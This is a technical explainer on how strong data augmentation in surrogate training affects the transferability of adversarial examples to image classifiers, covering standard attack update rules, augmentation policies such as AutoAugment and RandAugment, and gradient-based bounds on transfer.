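# Strong Image Augmentation in Surrogate Training and the Transfer of Adversarial Examples

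## Transfer attacks and the two points at which images are transformed

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered so that an image classifier, a neural network that gives each image one label from a fixed list, gets the label wrong. The alteration is so slight that the image looks the same to a person. Adversarial examples often fool networks other than the one used to make them, a property called transferability. This lets an attacker attack a classifier without seeing inside it. The attacker computes the alteration on their own model, the surrogate, and then submits the altered image to the hidden model, the target.

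An attacker can randomly distort images at two points in this procedure. The first is while training the surrogate, through data augmentation. People who train image classifiers usually crop, flip, recolour or otherwise distort the training images at random so that the network does not simply memorise them, and an attacker can do the same. The second is while computing the alteration, when the surrogate's weights no longer change. Many attacks randomly distort the image at this point too.

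Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described both adversarial examples and their transfer in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered images of handwritten digits to fool a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, then tested the altered images on a smaller network with two hidden layers of 100. The smaller network misclassified 20.3% of them. It misclassified none of the images with random noise 1.5 times as large as the alterations, so the direction of the change mattered far more than its size.

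### Attacking a model without seeing it

An attacker with white-box access knows the target's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it, while a black-box attacker knows neither. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks, divides black-box methods by what the target returns. Some use its numerical scores and others use only its final label. Both kinds query the target repeatedly, often several thousand times according to *The Ultimate Combo* (Yun, Weingarten and colleagues, 2024). A transfer attack creates the adversarial image without querying the target.

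In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) used a transfer attack to fool Clarifai.com, a commercial recognition service, without knowing its model, training data or list of labels. They computed their adversarial images on several other models at once. An attacker can also train a surrogate from scratch, on the target's dataset or on similar data. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the share of examples that then transfer ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data.

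An untargeted attack succeeds if the model assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model assigns a class the attacker chose beforehand. The transfer success rate is the share of perturbed images crafted on the surrogate that succeed against the target model. Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer. When Liu and colleagues crafted untargeted examples on ResNet-152, a second network, VGG-16, misclassified 81% of them. Targeted examples crafted on a single model almost never transferred with their chosen label.

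Studies also measure transfer success differently, which affects comparisons between their percentages. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, count a transfer only if the surrogate and the target both label the clean image correctly and both mislabel the perturbed one. Wang and colleagues report the percentage of all perturbed images that the target mislabels, so a target that mislabels some clean images has a score above zero even before any perturbation.

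Most work on transfer limits the perturbation with the maximum norm, $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$, so no colour value of any pixel may change by more than the budget $\epsilon$. An ordinary image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows eight levels up or down. Wang and colleagues use 16/255 as their standard, and success rates rise steeply with the budget. Even small changes can have a large effect because an image has so many pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed this with a linear model in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If the model has $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, an attacker who moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\epsilon mn$, which grows with $n$ even though the change per input stays fixed.

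### Three update rules

Write $L(\theta,x,y)$ for the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on image $x$ with true label $y$: a number that is high when the model is wrong. The input gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in pixel space in which that loss rises fastest. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of full size along the signs of the gradient:

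$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ pulls any value that has left the budget back to its edge. PGD starts from a random point inside the budget; the same procedure from the clean image goes by the name iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM. PGD is the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

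The third rule adds memory. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, scale each gradient by the sum of its absolute values and add it to a running total $g$:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\rVert_1},\qquad x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

They call this MI-FGSM. Their defaults are a decay factor $\mu$ of 1.0 and ten steps of size $\epsilon/10$, which keep the result inside the budget without projection. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the chosen class and decreases the loss instead of increasing it.

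To see how the rules differ, suppose an image has three pixel values, (120, 64, 200), the budget is 8 levels, and the input gradient is (0.03, −0.002, 0.05). FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so it returns (128, 56, 208). The second value changes as much as the others although its gradient is much smaller.

Now suppose PGD starts at the random point (121, 65, 199) and takes three steps of 2 levels with signs (+, −, +), reaching (127, 59, 205). The gradient there is (0.02, −0.05, −0.03), so the third sign has flipped. The next step gives (129, 57, 203), and projection cuts 129 back to 128. With momentum, suppose the running total after three steps is (0.9, −1.2, 0.9). The new gradient, scaled, is (0.2, −0.5, −0.3), which makes the total (1.1, −1.7, 0.6). The third entry is still positive despite the flipped sign in the new gradient, so the third value rises to 207 instead of falling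 to 203.

These small differences have large effects on transfer. The table gives untargeted success rates in percent at a budget of 16/255. Dong and colleagues attacked from Inception-v3, and Wang and colleagues from ResNet-50. ViT is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 (target) | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 (target) | ViT (target) |
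|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 72.3 | 28.2 | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM, ten steps | 100.0 | 22.8 | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM, ten steps | 100.0 | 48.8 | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 |

A ten-step attack without momentum fools the surrogate more often than a one-step attack, but it is less successful on every target in the table. Adding momentum makes the ten-step attack transfer better than the one-step attack.

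### Two objectives with the same ingredients

Training a classifier with augmentation means finding weights that make the loss small on average over the images and random transformations $T$ of each image. An attack with random transformations also averages a loss over $T$, but looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the average large.

| | Augmentation in training | Transformation in the attack |
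|---|---|---|
| Objective | $\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{T\sim\mathcal{A}}\,[L(\theta,\,T(x),\,y)]$ | $\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{T\sim\mathcal{B}}\,[L(\theta_s,\,T(x+\delta),\,y)]$ |
| Solved for | the weights $\theta$ | the perturbation $\delta$ |
| Held fixed | the training images | one image and the surrogate's weights $\theta_s$ |
| Source of $T$ | the training policy $\mathcal{A}$ | the attacker's choice $\mathcal{B}$ |

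The weights $\theta_s$ on the right are a solution of the problem on the left, so the training policy affects every gradient the attacker computes. The two distributions $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{B}$ need not match. The attacker's gradient has to pass back through $T$ to reach the pixels, so $T$ must be differentiable. The trainer can use any distortion, because training needs only the gradient with respect to the weights.

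Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the objective on the right, in a targeted form, under the name Expectation Over Transformation. They had full access to the classifier and wanted perturbations that would survive changes of angle, lighting and camera noise; a turtle that they 3D-printed came out as "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs. They estimated the average by drawing fresh transformations at every gradient step. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, brought random transformation to the black-box problem, by resizing and padding the image at random before a step. Yun and colleagues give the general recipe: at each step of MI-FGSM, replace the single gradient with the mean over $m$ transformed copies,

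$$\bar g_{t+1} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(\theta_s,\,T_i(x^t),\,y).$$

Adversarial training recurs in the literature on surrogates. As Mądry and colleagues formulate it, an inner step finds the perturbation of each training image that most increases the loss, and an outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

### How a perturbation overfits

Xie and colleagues adopted random transformations because Dong and colleagues had concluded that a perturbation can overfit the surrogate, much as a model can overfit its training set. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of I-FGSM steps on Inception-v3 from one to ten, success on Inception-v3 rose from 72.3% to 100%, while success on three other networks gradually fell. Their explanation is that different networks have similar but not identical decision boundaries, so around any picture one network has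 odd regions of error that the others lack, and an attack that greedily increases the loss ends up in one of them.

Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, spelled out the correspondence. The surrogate is like the training data, the adversarial example is like the parameters, and the unseen targets are like the test data. Remedies for overfitting can therefore be applied to attacks. Momentum serves as a better optimiser, and attacking several surrogates together is like adding more data. Training several networks takes a lot of compute, so Lin and colleagues proposed "model augmentation", which treats $f(T(x))$ as a new model when the transformation $T$ leaves the loss roughly unchanged, $L(T(x))\approx L(x)$. They tested this for the scaling of pixel values on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, and found that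 the average loss was stable for factors between 0.1 and 1.3.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, turned the analogy into a theorem for attacks on several surrogates. Let $L_P(z)$ be the expected loss of an adversarial example $z$ over a whole distribution of models, and $L_E(z)$ its average loss over the $N$ surrogates the attacker holds. If $z^*$ is the most transferable example within the budget, then

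$$L_P(z^*) - L_P(z) \le 2\,\sup_{z}\,|L_P(z) - L_E(z)|.$$

So if the surrogates' average is within 0.1 of the population's for every image, the attacker's image falls at most 0.2 short of the best possible one. This is the standard argument about generalisation from a sample, with models in place of data points.

It assumes that training the surrogates amounts to drawing from the distribution that defines $L_P$. An attacker with one ResNet-50 has a single draw, and a vision transformer trained elsewhere with another recipe is hardly a second draw from the same distribution. Transformed copies of a model do not solve this, because they all share one set of weights. Model augmentation also requires $T$ to preserve the loss approximately while changing its gradient. If $T$ left the loss exactly unchanged at every point within the budget, the "new" model would have the same gradients as the old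 one and would add nothing.

In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, Guo, Liu and colleagues try to justify the step from one surrogate to many by arguing that the target and surrogate are neighbours because both classify well. But they measure distance by the difference in average loss, so two models with the same average loss are at distance zero even if their input gradients point in different directions. Liu and colleagues found that the gradient directions of different ImageNet models were orthogonal.

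Szegedy and colleagues concluded from their experiments that adversarial examples are "not just the results of overfitting to a particular model", because the examples also fooled networks trained on data that did not overlap with the first network's. More optimisation steps do not always reduce transfer. When Liu and colleagues allowed a larger distortion, images from 100 steps transferred about as well as images from a single gradient step.

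Lin and colleagues' analogy is weakest when applied to surrogate training. Transforming images during the attack regularises the perturbation, which is what overfits, whereas augmenting them during training regularises the surrogate, which corresponds to the data in the analogy. A surrogate that generalises better to new photographs need not yield perturbations that generalise better to new models. Zhang and colleagues report that, of the augmentations they tried, those that gave the best generalisation did worst in transfer attacks.

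Their finding conflicts with an earlier large study of real-world services, which reported no strong correlation between augmentation and transfer. The first question is therefore whether strong augmentation in the surrogate's training raises or lowers the transfer success rate. The second is whether training the surrogate with strong augmentation makes attack-time transformation unnecessary. Augmentation pushes a network towards giving the same output for $x$ and $T(x)$, and if a network did so perfectly, even on perturbed images, averaging over $T$ in the attack would be redundant.

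## What strong augmentation policies do to training images

Strong augmentation adds harsher distortions to the usual random crops, flips and slight colour shifts. Two well-known recipes are AutoAugment, a list of distortions found by a search algorithm, and RandAugment, which draws distortions at random. Both make a new draw each time a photograph is used. ImageNet, the usual training set for large image classifiers, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and a network that trains on it for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) is trained on about 100 different versions of each photograph.

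### Random resized crops and colour jitter

Random resized cropping cuts a rectangle out of the photograph and rescales it to the network's input size, usually 224 × 224 pixels. The rectangle usually covers between 8% and 100% of the photograph's area, with every value equally likely, and its ratio of width to height lies between 3/4 and 4/3. These ranges come from *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), which described GoogLeNet. With them, the average crop keeps 54% of the photograph, and nearly one crop in five keeps less than a quarter.

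No fixed threshold separates heavy cropping from ordinary cropping. The most useful measure is the smallest share of the image's area that a crop may keep, and the standard ImageNet crop is already heavy by that measure. Crops are much lighter for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel images. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure, which pads the image by four pixels on each side and cuts out a random 32 × 32 window. Even a window in the corner keeps 28 × 28 of the original pixels, or 77%, and objects never change size. "Random cropping" is therefore a much milder change in a CIFAR-10 study than in an ImageNet study.

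Training on very small crops lowers accuracy. *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches* (2022) trained ResNet-50 on random square patches of ImageNet images. Accuracy was 66.5% with 64-pixel patches, 72.4% with 96 and 74.7% with 128, against 78.4% on full 224-pixel images. A 64-pixel patch holds 8% of the pixels in a 224-pixel image, the same share as the smallest standard crop. But each network trained on patches of a single size, so the experiment probably overstates how much random resized cropping lowers accuracy, since that method mixes small crops with large ones. Small patches also slowed training. With 96-pixel patches, accuracy was 70.8% after 100 epochs and 72.2% after 320.

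Colour jitter multiplies an image's brightness, contrast and saturation by random factors. If the factors range from 0.6 to 1.4, the lowest brightness factor turns a pixel value of 200 into 120. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* credits the method to Andrew Howard's 2013 work and found it useful against overfitting "to some extent". Some attackers also apply colour jitter or AutoAugment while computing the perturbation.

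### AutoAugment

*AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) uses a search algorithm to choose distortions from 16 operations. The table groups the operations by what they alter. The ranges are for images 331 pixels wide.

| What it alters | Operation | Effect | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Rotate | turns the image | up to 30° either way |
| Geometry | ShearX, ShearY | slants it along one axis | up to 0.3 either way |
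| Geometry | TranslateX, TranslateY | shifts it | up to 150 pixels either way |
| Colour | Color, Contrast, Brightness | scales saturation, contrast or brightness | factor 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Colour | Posterize | stores each value with fewer bits | 4 to 8 bits |
| Colour | Solarize | inverts all values above a threshold | threshold 0 to 256 |
| Colour | AutoContrast, Equalize, Invert | stretches the tones to the full range, evens out their histogram, or inverts them | none |
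| Fine detail | Sharpness | blurs or sharpens | factor 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Missing regions | Cutout | turns a random square grey | side up to 60 pixels |
| Mixed-in content | Sample Pairing | blends in another image | weight up to 0.4 |

The groups overlap a little, because geometric operations also remove content. Shifting a 224-pixel-wide image 90 pixels to the left removes its leftmost 90 columns, or 40% of the image, which is far more than Cutout removes.

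An AutoAugment policy is a list of pairs of operations, and each operation has its own probability and magnitude. With 16 operations, ten magnitudes and eleven probabilities, there are $(16\times10\times11)^2$, or about 3.1 million, possible pairs. A controller network generated policies of five pairs each. A small classifier was trained with each policy, and its accuracy on held-out images served as the controller's reward. The search covered about 15,000 policies for each dataset. For ImageNet, it took 15,000 GPU hours even though the small classifiers trained on only 6,000 images from 120 classes. Cubuk and colleagues then combined the five best policies into a list of 25 pairs. During final training, each image gets one pair from this list at random.

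The first pair in the ImageNet list is Posterize with probability 0.4 and magnitude 8, then Rotate with probability 0.6 and magnitude 9. In PyTorch, those magnitudes mean posterizing to 4 bits per value and rotating by 30°, according to *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2._auto_augment*. Of the images that draw this pair, 24% are unchanged, 16% are only posterized, 36% are only rotated and 24% are both posterized and rotated.

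The ImageNet list consists mostly of colour operations. Only seven of its 25 pairs contain a geometric operation (Rotate in six, ShearX in one), and given the operations' probabilities, applying the list rotates or shears about 17% of images. It includes neither Cutout nor Sample Pairing, and five of its pairs are duplicates.

### RandAugment

*RandAugment* (2019) removes the separate search, which its abstract describes as an obstacle to large-scale adoption. Its two settings are $N$, the number of operations applied to each image, and $M$, a magnitude from 0 to 10 that all of them share. For each image, it draws $N$ operations uniformly from a fixed set of 14. The set contains the operations in the table except Invert, Cutout and Sample Pairing, plus "identity", which does nothing. The best setting for ResNet-50 on ImageNet was $N=2$ and $M=9$, applied after the usual random crop and flip.

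With $N=2$, RandAugment draws two operations, with replacement, from a set of 14, five of which are geometric. The chance of drawing at least one geometric operation is therefore $1-(9/14)^2$, or 59%, against about 17% for AutoAugment's ImageNet list. RandAugment thus produces far more rotated, slanted and shifted training images for a surrogate than AutoAugment does, although the crop changes scale and position under both.

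Take a photograph of a dog on a lawn, 500 pixels wide and 375 high.

1. The crop draws an area of 40% and a width-to-height ratio of 1.2, which gives a rectangle of 300 × 250 pixels. Rescaling it to 224 × 224 makes the dog a sixth narrower for its height.
2. The flip has a 50% chance, and here it mirrors the image.
3. The first RandAugment draw is Rotate. In the code of Google's TensorFlow library, $M=9$ means 9/10 of the maximum of 30°, so the image turns by 27°, and a coin flip decides the direction. This leaves four empty corners, about 15% of the picture, which the code fills with a mirror image of the nearby pixels.
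4. The second draw is Color, with a factor of $0.9\times1.8+0.1=1.72$. The code finds the grey version of each pixel and moves the pixel 1.72 times as far from that grey as it was. A brown pixel on the dog's coat with values (200, 120, 80) has a grey value of 139, so it becomes roughly (244, 106, 38), a vivid orange.

The augmented image is still labelled "dog". The colour step alone changed one pixel value by 44 levels, while an attacker with the common budget of 16/255 can change it by at most 16. The distortion is larger than an adversarial perturbation, but its direction is not chosen to raise the loss.

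The same settings have a much weaker effect in PyTorch, where $M$ runs from 0 to 30 by default, so 9 is less than a third of the maximum. The table compares the two libraries at $M=9$ on a 224-pixel image.

| Operation | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate | 27° | 9° |
| Shear | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Translate | 90 pixels | 30 pixels |
| Color, Contrast, Brightness, Sharpness | factor 1.72 | factor 0.73 or 1.27 |
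| Posterize | 3 bits | 7 bits |
| Solarize | inverts values from 230 up | inverts values above 178 |
| Cutout | 72-pixel square | not in the set |

TensorFlow's version also draws from a slightly different set of operations, which includes Cutout and Invert. So "RandAugment with $N=2$, $M=9$" does not fully describe how someone trained a surrogate unless we also know the library.

A larger $M$ does not always mean a stronger distortion. In the TensorFlow code, the Color factor is 1 at $M=5$, so the operation does nothing, while smaller values of $M$ wash the colours out and larger ones exaggerate them. Posterize and Solarize get weaker as $M$ rises. Posterize, for example, leaves 2 bits at $M=5$ and 3 bits at $M=9$. In PyTorch's version, every operation that uses $M$ gets stronger as $M$ grows. Anyone who plots transfer success against $M$ needs to check which behaviour their code has.

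PyTorch also includes a later policy, TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation at a random magnitude. Its ranges are much wider, with rotations of up to 135°.

### Labels

All of these operations keep the original label, even when it no longer fits the image. Sample Pairing can blend 40% of another photograph into the image, and the network is still trained to give the first photograph's label. A crop that keeps 8% of the dog photograph may show only grass, but the network is still trained to label it a dog.

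Whether a transformation is suitable also depends on the dataset. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial AutoAugment*, point out that mirroring suits photographs but not the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. AutoAugment's search often chose Invert for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and almost never for CIFAR-10. A digit is still recognisable after its colours are inverted, but a colour-inverted frog doesn't resemble anything in the CIFAR-10 test set.

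By contrast, mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportion, CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area, and label smoothing leaves the image unchanged and moves a little of the label's weight from the correct class to the others.

### Accuracy gains and bundled recipes

These policies were designed to raise clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images), and AutoAugment's search rewarded only that. *RandAugment* notes that earlier learned policies also made networks more robust to common image corruptions, but that was a side effect, and corruptions are not adversarial perturbations.

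In May 2018 Cubuk and colleagues reported that AutoAugment raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.3% to 77.6%. In September 2019 *RandAugment* reported a rise from 84.0% to 85.0% for the larger EfficientNet-B7. The published version, *Randaugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2020), reported that RandAugment beat AutoAugment by 0.6 percentage points on that network.

It is hard to say how much of such a gain comes from the policy. The 76.3% baseline for ResNet-50 came from another team's earlier paper, and the AutoAugment network trained for 270 epochs. The method partly requires this long schedule, since the small classifiers in the search needed more than 80 to 100 epochs to benefit fully from just five pairs. *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches* cites 78.4% for a ResNet-50 trained for only 88 epochs with FFCV, a fast data-loading library. Two ResNet-50 recipes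 can differ by 2.1 points, which is more than AutoAugment's gain.

The AutoAugment experiments on CIFAR-10 have a similar problem. A Wide-ResNet-28-10 had a 3.9% error rate with basic augmentation, 3.1% with Cutout added, and 2.6% with both AutoAugment and Cutout. Cubuk and colleagues then replaced the learned policy with random ones and got 3.1% on average, which they describe as an appreciable improvement over the baseline. But those runs apparently kept the Cutout step, so on these numbers the random policies added nothing to the improvement from Cutout alone.

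The effect of RandAugment is even harder to isolate in newer ImageNet recipes, which commonly combine it with mixup, CutMix, label smoothing, several hundred epochs of training, and weight averaging, which uses a running average of the weights during training as the final network. If one released ResNet-50 comes from an old recipe and another from a new one, they differ in most of these respects at once, so we can learn little about RandAugment itself from a difference in how well their perturbations transfer.

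The ingredients also interact. Rebuffi and colleagues trained networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy, the share of test images a network still labels correctly under attack, at a budget of 8/255. Without weight averaging, a network trained with mixup did worse at its best point than one trained with plain padding and cropping. With weight averaging, mixup outperformed padding and cropping by 0.91 points, and CutMix did so by 3.06. Three earlier papers had concluded that such augmentation did not help adversarial training.

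These networks were adversarially trained, and the numbers measure robust accuracy rather than transfer success, so they do not carry over to ordinary surrogates. Experiments on ordinary surrogates still face the same problem. To isolate the effect of a policy, a researcher has to train two surrogates from scratch that differ only in that policy, and even then the result may hold only for the schedule and weight averaging that both used.

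## How augmentation during training changes a surrogate's gradients

Augmentation during training affects transfer mainly by changing the surrogate's input gradients. Most analyses describe the change with two quantities, smoothness and gradient similarity.

### Smoothness and gradient similarity

Write $L_F$ and $L_G$ for the losses of the surrogate $F$ and the target $G$. Their gradient similarity at an image $x$ with label $y$ is the cosine of the angle between their input gradients:

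$$S(x,y)=\frac{\nabla_x L_F(x,y)\cdot\nabla_x L_G(x,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x L_F(x,y)\rVert_2\,\lVert\nabla_x L_G(x,y)\rVert_2}.$$

The cosine similarity between two models' input gradients is 1 if both losses rise fastest in the same direction and 0 if the directions are at right angles. Typical values are small because images have many dimensions. Two random directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images usually have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 0.141 between a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 that they trained on CIFAR-10 without any of the augmentations they were testing.

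Smoothness is a property of a single model and describes how slowly its loss gradient changes with the input. The Hessian $H_F(x)=\nabla_x^2 L_F(x,y)$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, and a small step $\delta$ changes the gradient by about $H_F\delta$. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue, $\sigma(H_F)$, gives the fastest change in any direction. If it is 10 and the gradient has length 1, a step of length 0.05 can change the gradient by half its length. Zhang and colleagues compare models by the average of this eigenvalue over images, and write $\overline{\sigma}_F$ for its maximum over images. Smaller values mean a smoother model.

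*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) had already found that local roughness in the surrogate's loss harms transfer, and suggested averaging the gradient over nearby points. *TRS* (2021) used smoothness and gradient similarity to derive bounds on transfer. It described smoothness with a single constant that limits how fast the gradient can change anywhere in the input space. The eigenvalue never exceeds that constant, and researchers can estimate the eigenvalue from a sample of images.

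### A lower bound on transfer

Zhang and colleagues adapted the bound from *TRS*. Let $\epsilon$ be the greatest Euclidean length of the perturbation $\delta$, $1-\alpha$ the probability that $\delta$ fools the surrogate, $\gamma_F$ and $\gamma_G$ the two models' error rates on clean images, and $\underline{S}$ the lowest gradient similarity on any image. Then the probability of transfer is at least

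$$(1-\alpha)-(\gamma_F+\gamma_G)-\frac{\epsilon(1+\alpha)-c_F(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon-c_G}-\frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon-c_G}\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}},$$

where

$$c_F=\min_{(x,y)}\frac{\min_{y'\neq y}L_F(x+\delta,y')-L_F(x,y)-\overline{\sigma}_F\epsilon^2/2}{\lVert\nabla_x L_F(x,y)\rVert_2}$$

and $c_G$ is the same expression for the target, with a maximum over images in place of the outer minimum and a plus sign before the curvature term. This is the form that follows from the revised proof. Zhang and colleagues credit Yuhang Zhou with pointing out an error in the original one.

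The proof has four steps.

1. A transfer, as Zhang and colleagues count it, consists of four events: two correct labels on the clean image and two wrong ones on the perturbed image. Their joint probability is at least one minus the sum of the probabilities that each fails. This gives the terms in $\alpha$, $\gamma_F$ and $\gamma_G$, and leaves only the probability that the target withstands the perturbation.
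2. The surrogate's loss at $x+\delta$ equals its clean loss, plus the slope term $\delta\cdot\nabla_x L_F$, plus a curvature term of at most $\overline{\sigma}_F\epsilon^2/2$. If $\delta$ fools the surrogate, its component along the surrogate's gradient must therefore be at least $c_F$.
3. Two vectors of length 1 whose cosine is $S$ lie $\sqrt{2-2S}$ apart. The component of $\delta$ along the target's gradient is therefore at least $c_F-\epsilon\sqrt{2-2S}$.
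4. If that component is at least $c_G$, the perturbation fools the target too. An inequality that turns an average into a probability completes the proof.

The attacker can raise the bound by using an attack that fools the surrogate more often, choosing a more accurate surrogate, making the surrogate smoother (which raises $c_F$), or aligning its gradients better with the target's. The bound assumes that $c_G$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, and its curvature and similarity terms are worst cases over the distribution. *TRS* extends its version of the bound from the Euclidean norm to the maximum norm, which most attacks use.

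The bound is too loose to predict a success rate. On any image where $\delta$ fools the surrogate, the slope term is at most $\epsilon$ times the gradient's length, so $c_F$ cannot exceed $\epsilon$. An accurate target has almost no loss on some clean images, so in practice $c_G$ is not negative. Even in the best case, with $c_F=\epsilon$, $c_G=0$ and no errors, the bound is only $1-\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}}$, which is positive only if the lowest cosine exceeds 0.5. At the measured average of 0.141 it equals −0.31, which any probability satisfies, although PGD perturbations transferred between these two architectures about 71% of the time at 8/255. The bound helps identify which properties may matter, but experiments are needed to show that they do.

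Smoothness can also work against the attacker. *TRS* proves an upper bound on transfer as well as a lower one, and smoother models with nearly orthogonal gradients have a smaller upper bound. Smoothness tightens both bounds because the gradients at the clean image better predict what happens at the perturbed one. *TRS* used this as a defence, training several networks together to be smooth and to have orthogonal gradients. On CIFAR-10, this ensemble kept over 25% accuracy against transferred perturbations with a budget of 0.06 (about 15/255), while the other ensembles in the comparison kept less than 6%.

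Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, apply a similar upper bound to the defender's side and conclude that less smooth targets resist transfer better. In their formula, though, more curvature raises the bound if everything else stays fixed, so their conclusion depends on gradient similarity falling at the same time. It did fall in their experiments, where lowering the learning rate made the targets less smooth and less aligned with the surrogates, and improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%.

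Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates with different augmentations and regularisers, then regressed transfer success on smoothness and gradient similarity. Together, the two explained between 69% and 92% of the variance, depending on the dataset, target and budget. For a ResNet-50 target on CIFAR-10, the correlation between success and gradient similarity fell from 0.91 at a budget of 4/255 to 0.76 at 16/255, while the correlation with smoothness rose from 0.54 to 0.75. This makes sense because a larger perturbation moves further from the point where the attacker first computed the gradient. An attacker cannot run this regression in practice, because measuring gradient similarity requires the target's gradients.

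### What averaging over augmented images penalises

Suppose augmentation turns $x$ into $x+u$, where $u$ is random with mean zero and covariance matrix $C$. Expanding the loss to second order gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x+u)]\approx L(x)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(HC)=L(x)+\tfrac12\sum_i s_i^2\;v_i^{\top}Hv_i.$$

The slope term vanishes because $u$ averages to zero. The $v_i$ are the directions in which augmentation moves the image, $s_i^2$ is the variance of the movement along $v_i$, and $v_i^{\top}Hv_i$ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Training on augmented images therefore approximates training on the clean image with an added penalty on curvature. The penalty is largest in the directions where augmentation moves the image most, and zero in directions where it never moves the image.

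For a linear model with squared error, the expansion is exact, and the penalty is $w^{\top}Cw$ for weights $w$. *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (2022) analyses this case and treats augmentation as ordinary weight regularisation that depends on the data. Networks with ReLU activations are linear in pieces, so their Hessian is $J^{\top}AJ$ almost everywhere. Here $J$ holds the derivatives of the output scores with respect to the pixels, and $A$ the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. The penalty then becomes

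$$\tfrac12\sum_i s_i^2\,(Jv_i)^{\top}A\,(Jv_i),$$

which is small if the scores barely change when the image moves along $v_i$. *A Data-Augmentation Is Worth A Thousand Samples* (2022) derives a penalty of this kind and shows that it leads to TangentProp, a method from 1992 that directly penalises a network's response to small rotations, shifts and similar changes. In *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (2018) the same term appears as the variance of the output over augmented copies, and for logistic and linear regression it does not depend on the labels. *Implicit Rugosity Regularization via Data Augmentation* (2019) reaches a related result through an upper bound on the augmented loss, whose extra term approximates a measure of the function's roughness at the training points.

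The matrix $A$ weakens the penalty as training proceeds. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, $A$ reduces to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the correct class. This value falls from 0.25 at $p=0.5$ to 0.0099 at $p=0.99$, so the penalty nearly disappears on images that the network classifies confidently.

A small example shows which curvature the penalty does not reduce. In it, an image has two coordinates, its overall brightness and the strength of a faint stripe pattern, and the loss has curvature 4 along brightness and 10 along the stripes. Training could flatten the loss in either direction. The table gives the second-order penalty for three ways of changing the training images, along with the largest eigenvalue, which measures smoothness.

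| | Original curvatures (4, 10) | Flatter in brightness (1, 10) | Flatter in stripes (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random brightness shifts, variance 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Random noise in both coordinates, variance 0.02 each | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Worst shift of length 0.2 in any direction | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 10 | 10 | 4 |

Random brightness shifts reward the network only for flattening the loss along brightness. The largest eigenvalue stays at 10, so the surrogate is no smoother by the measure in the bound. Noise in both coordinates gives some reward for flattening the loss in the stripe direction, and the worst-case shift rewards only that.

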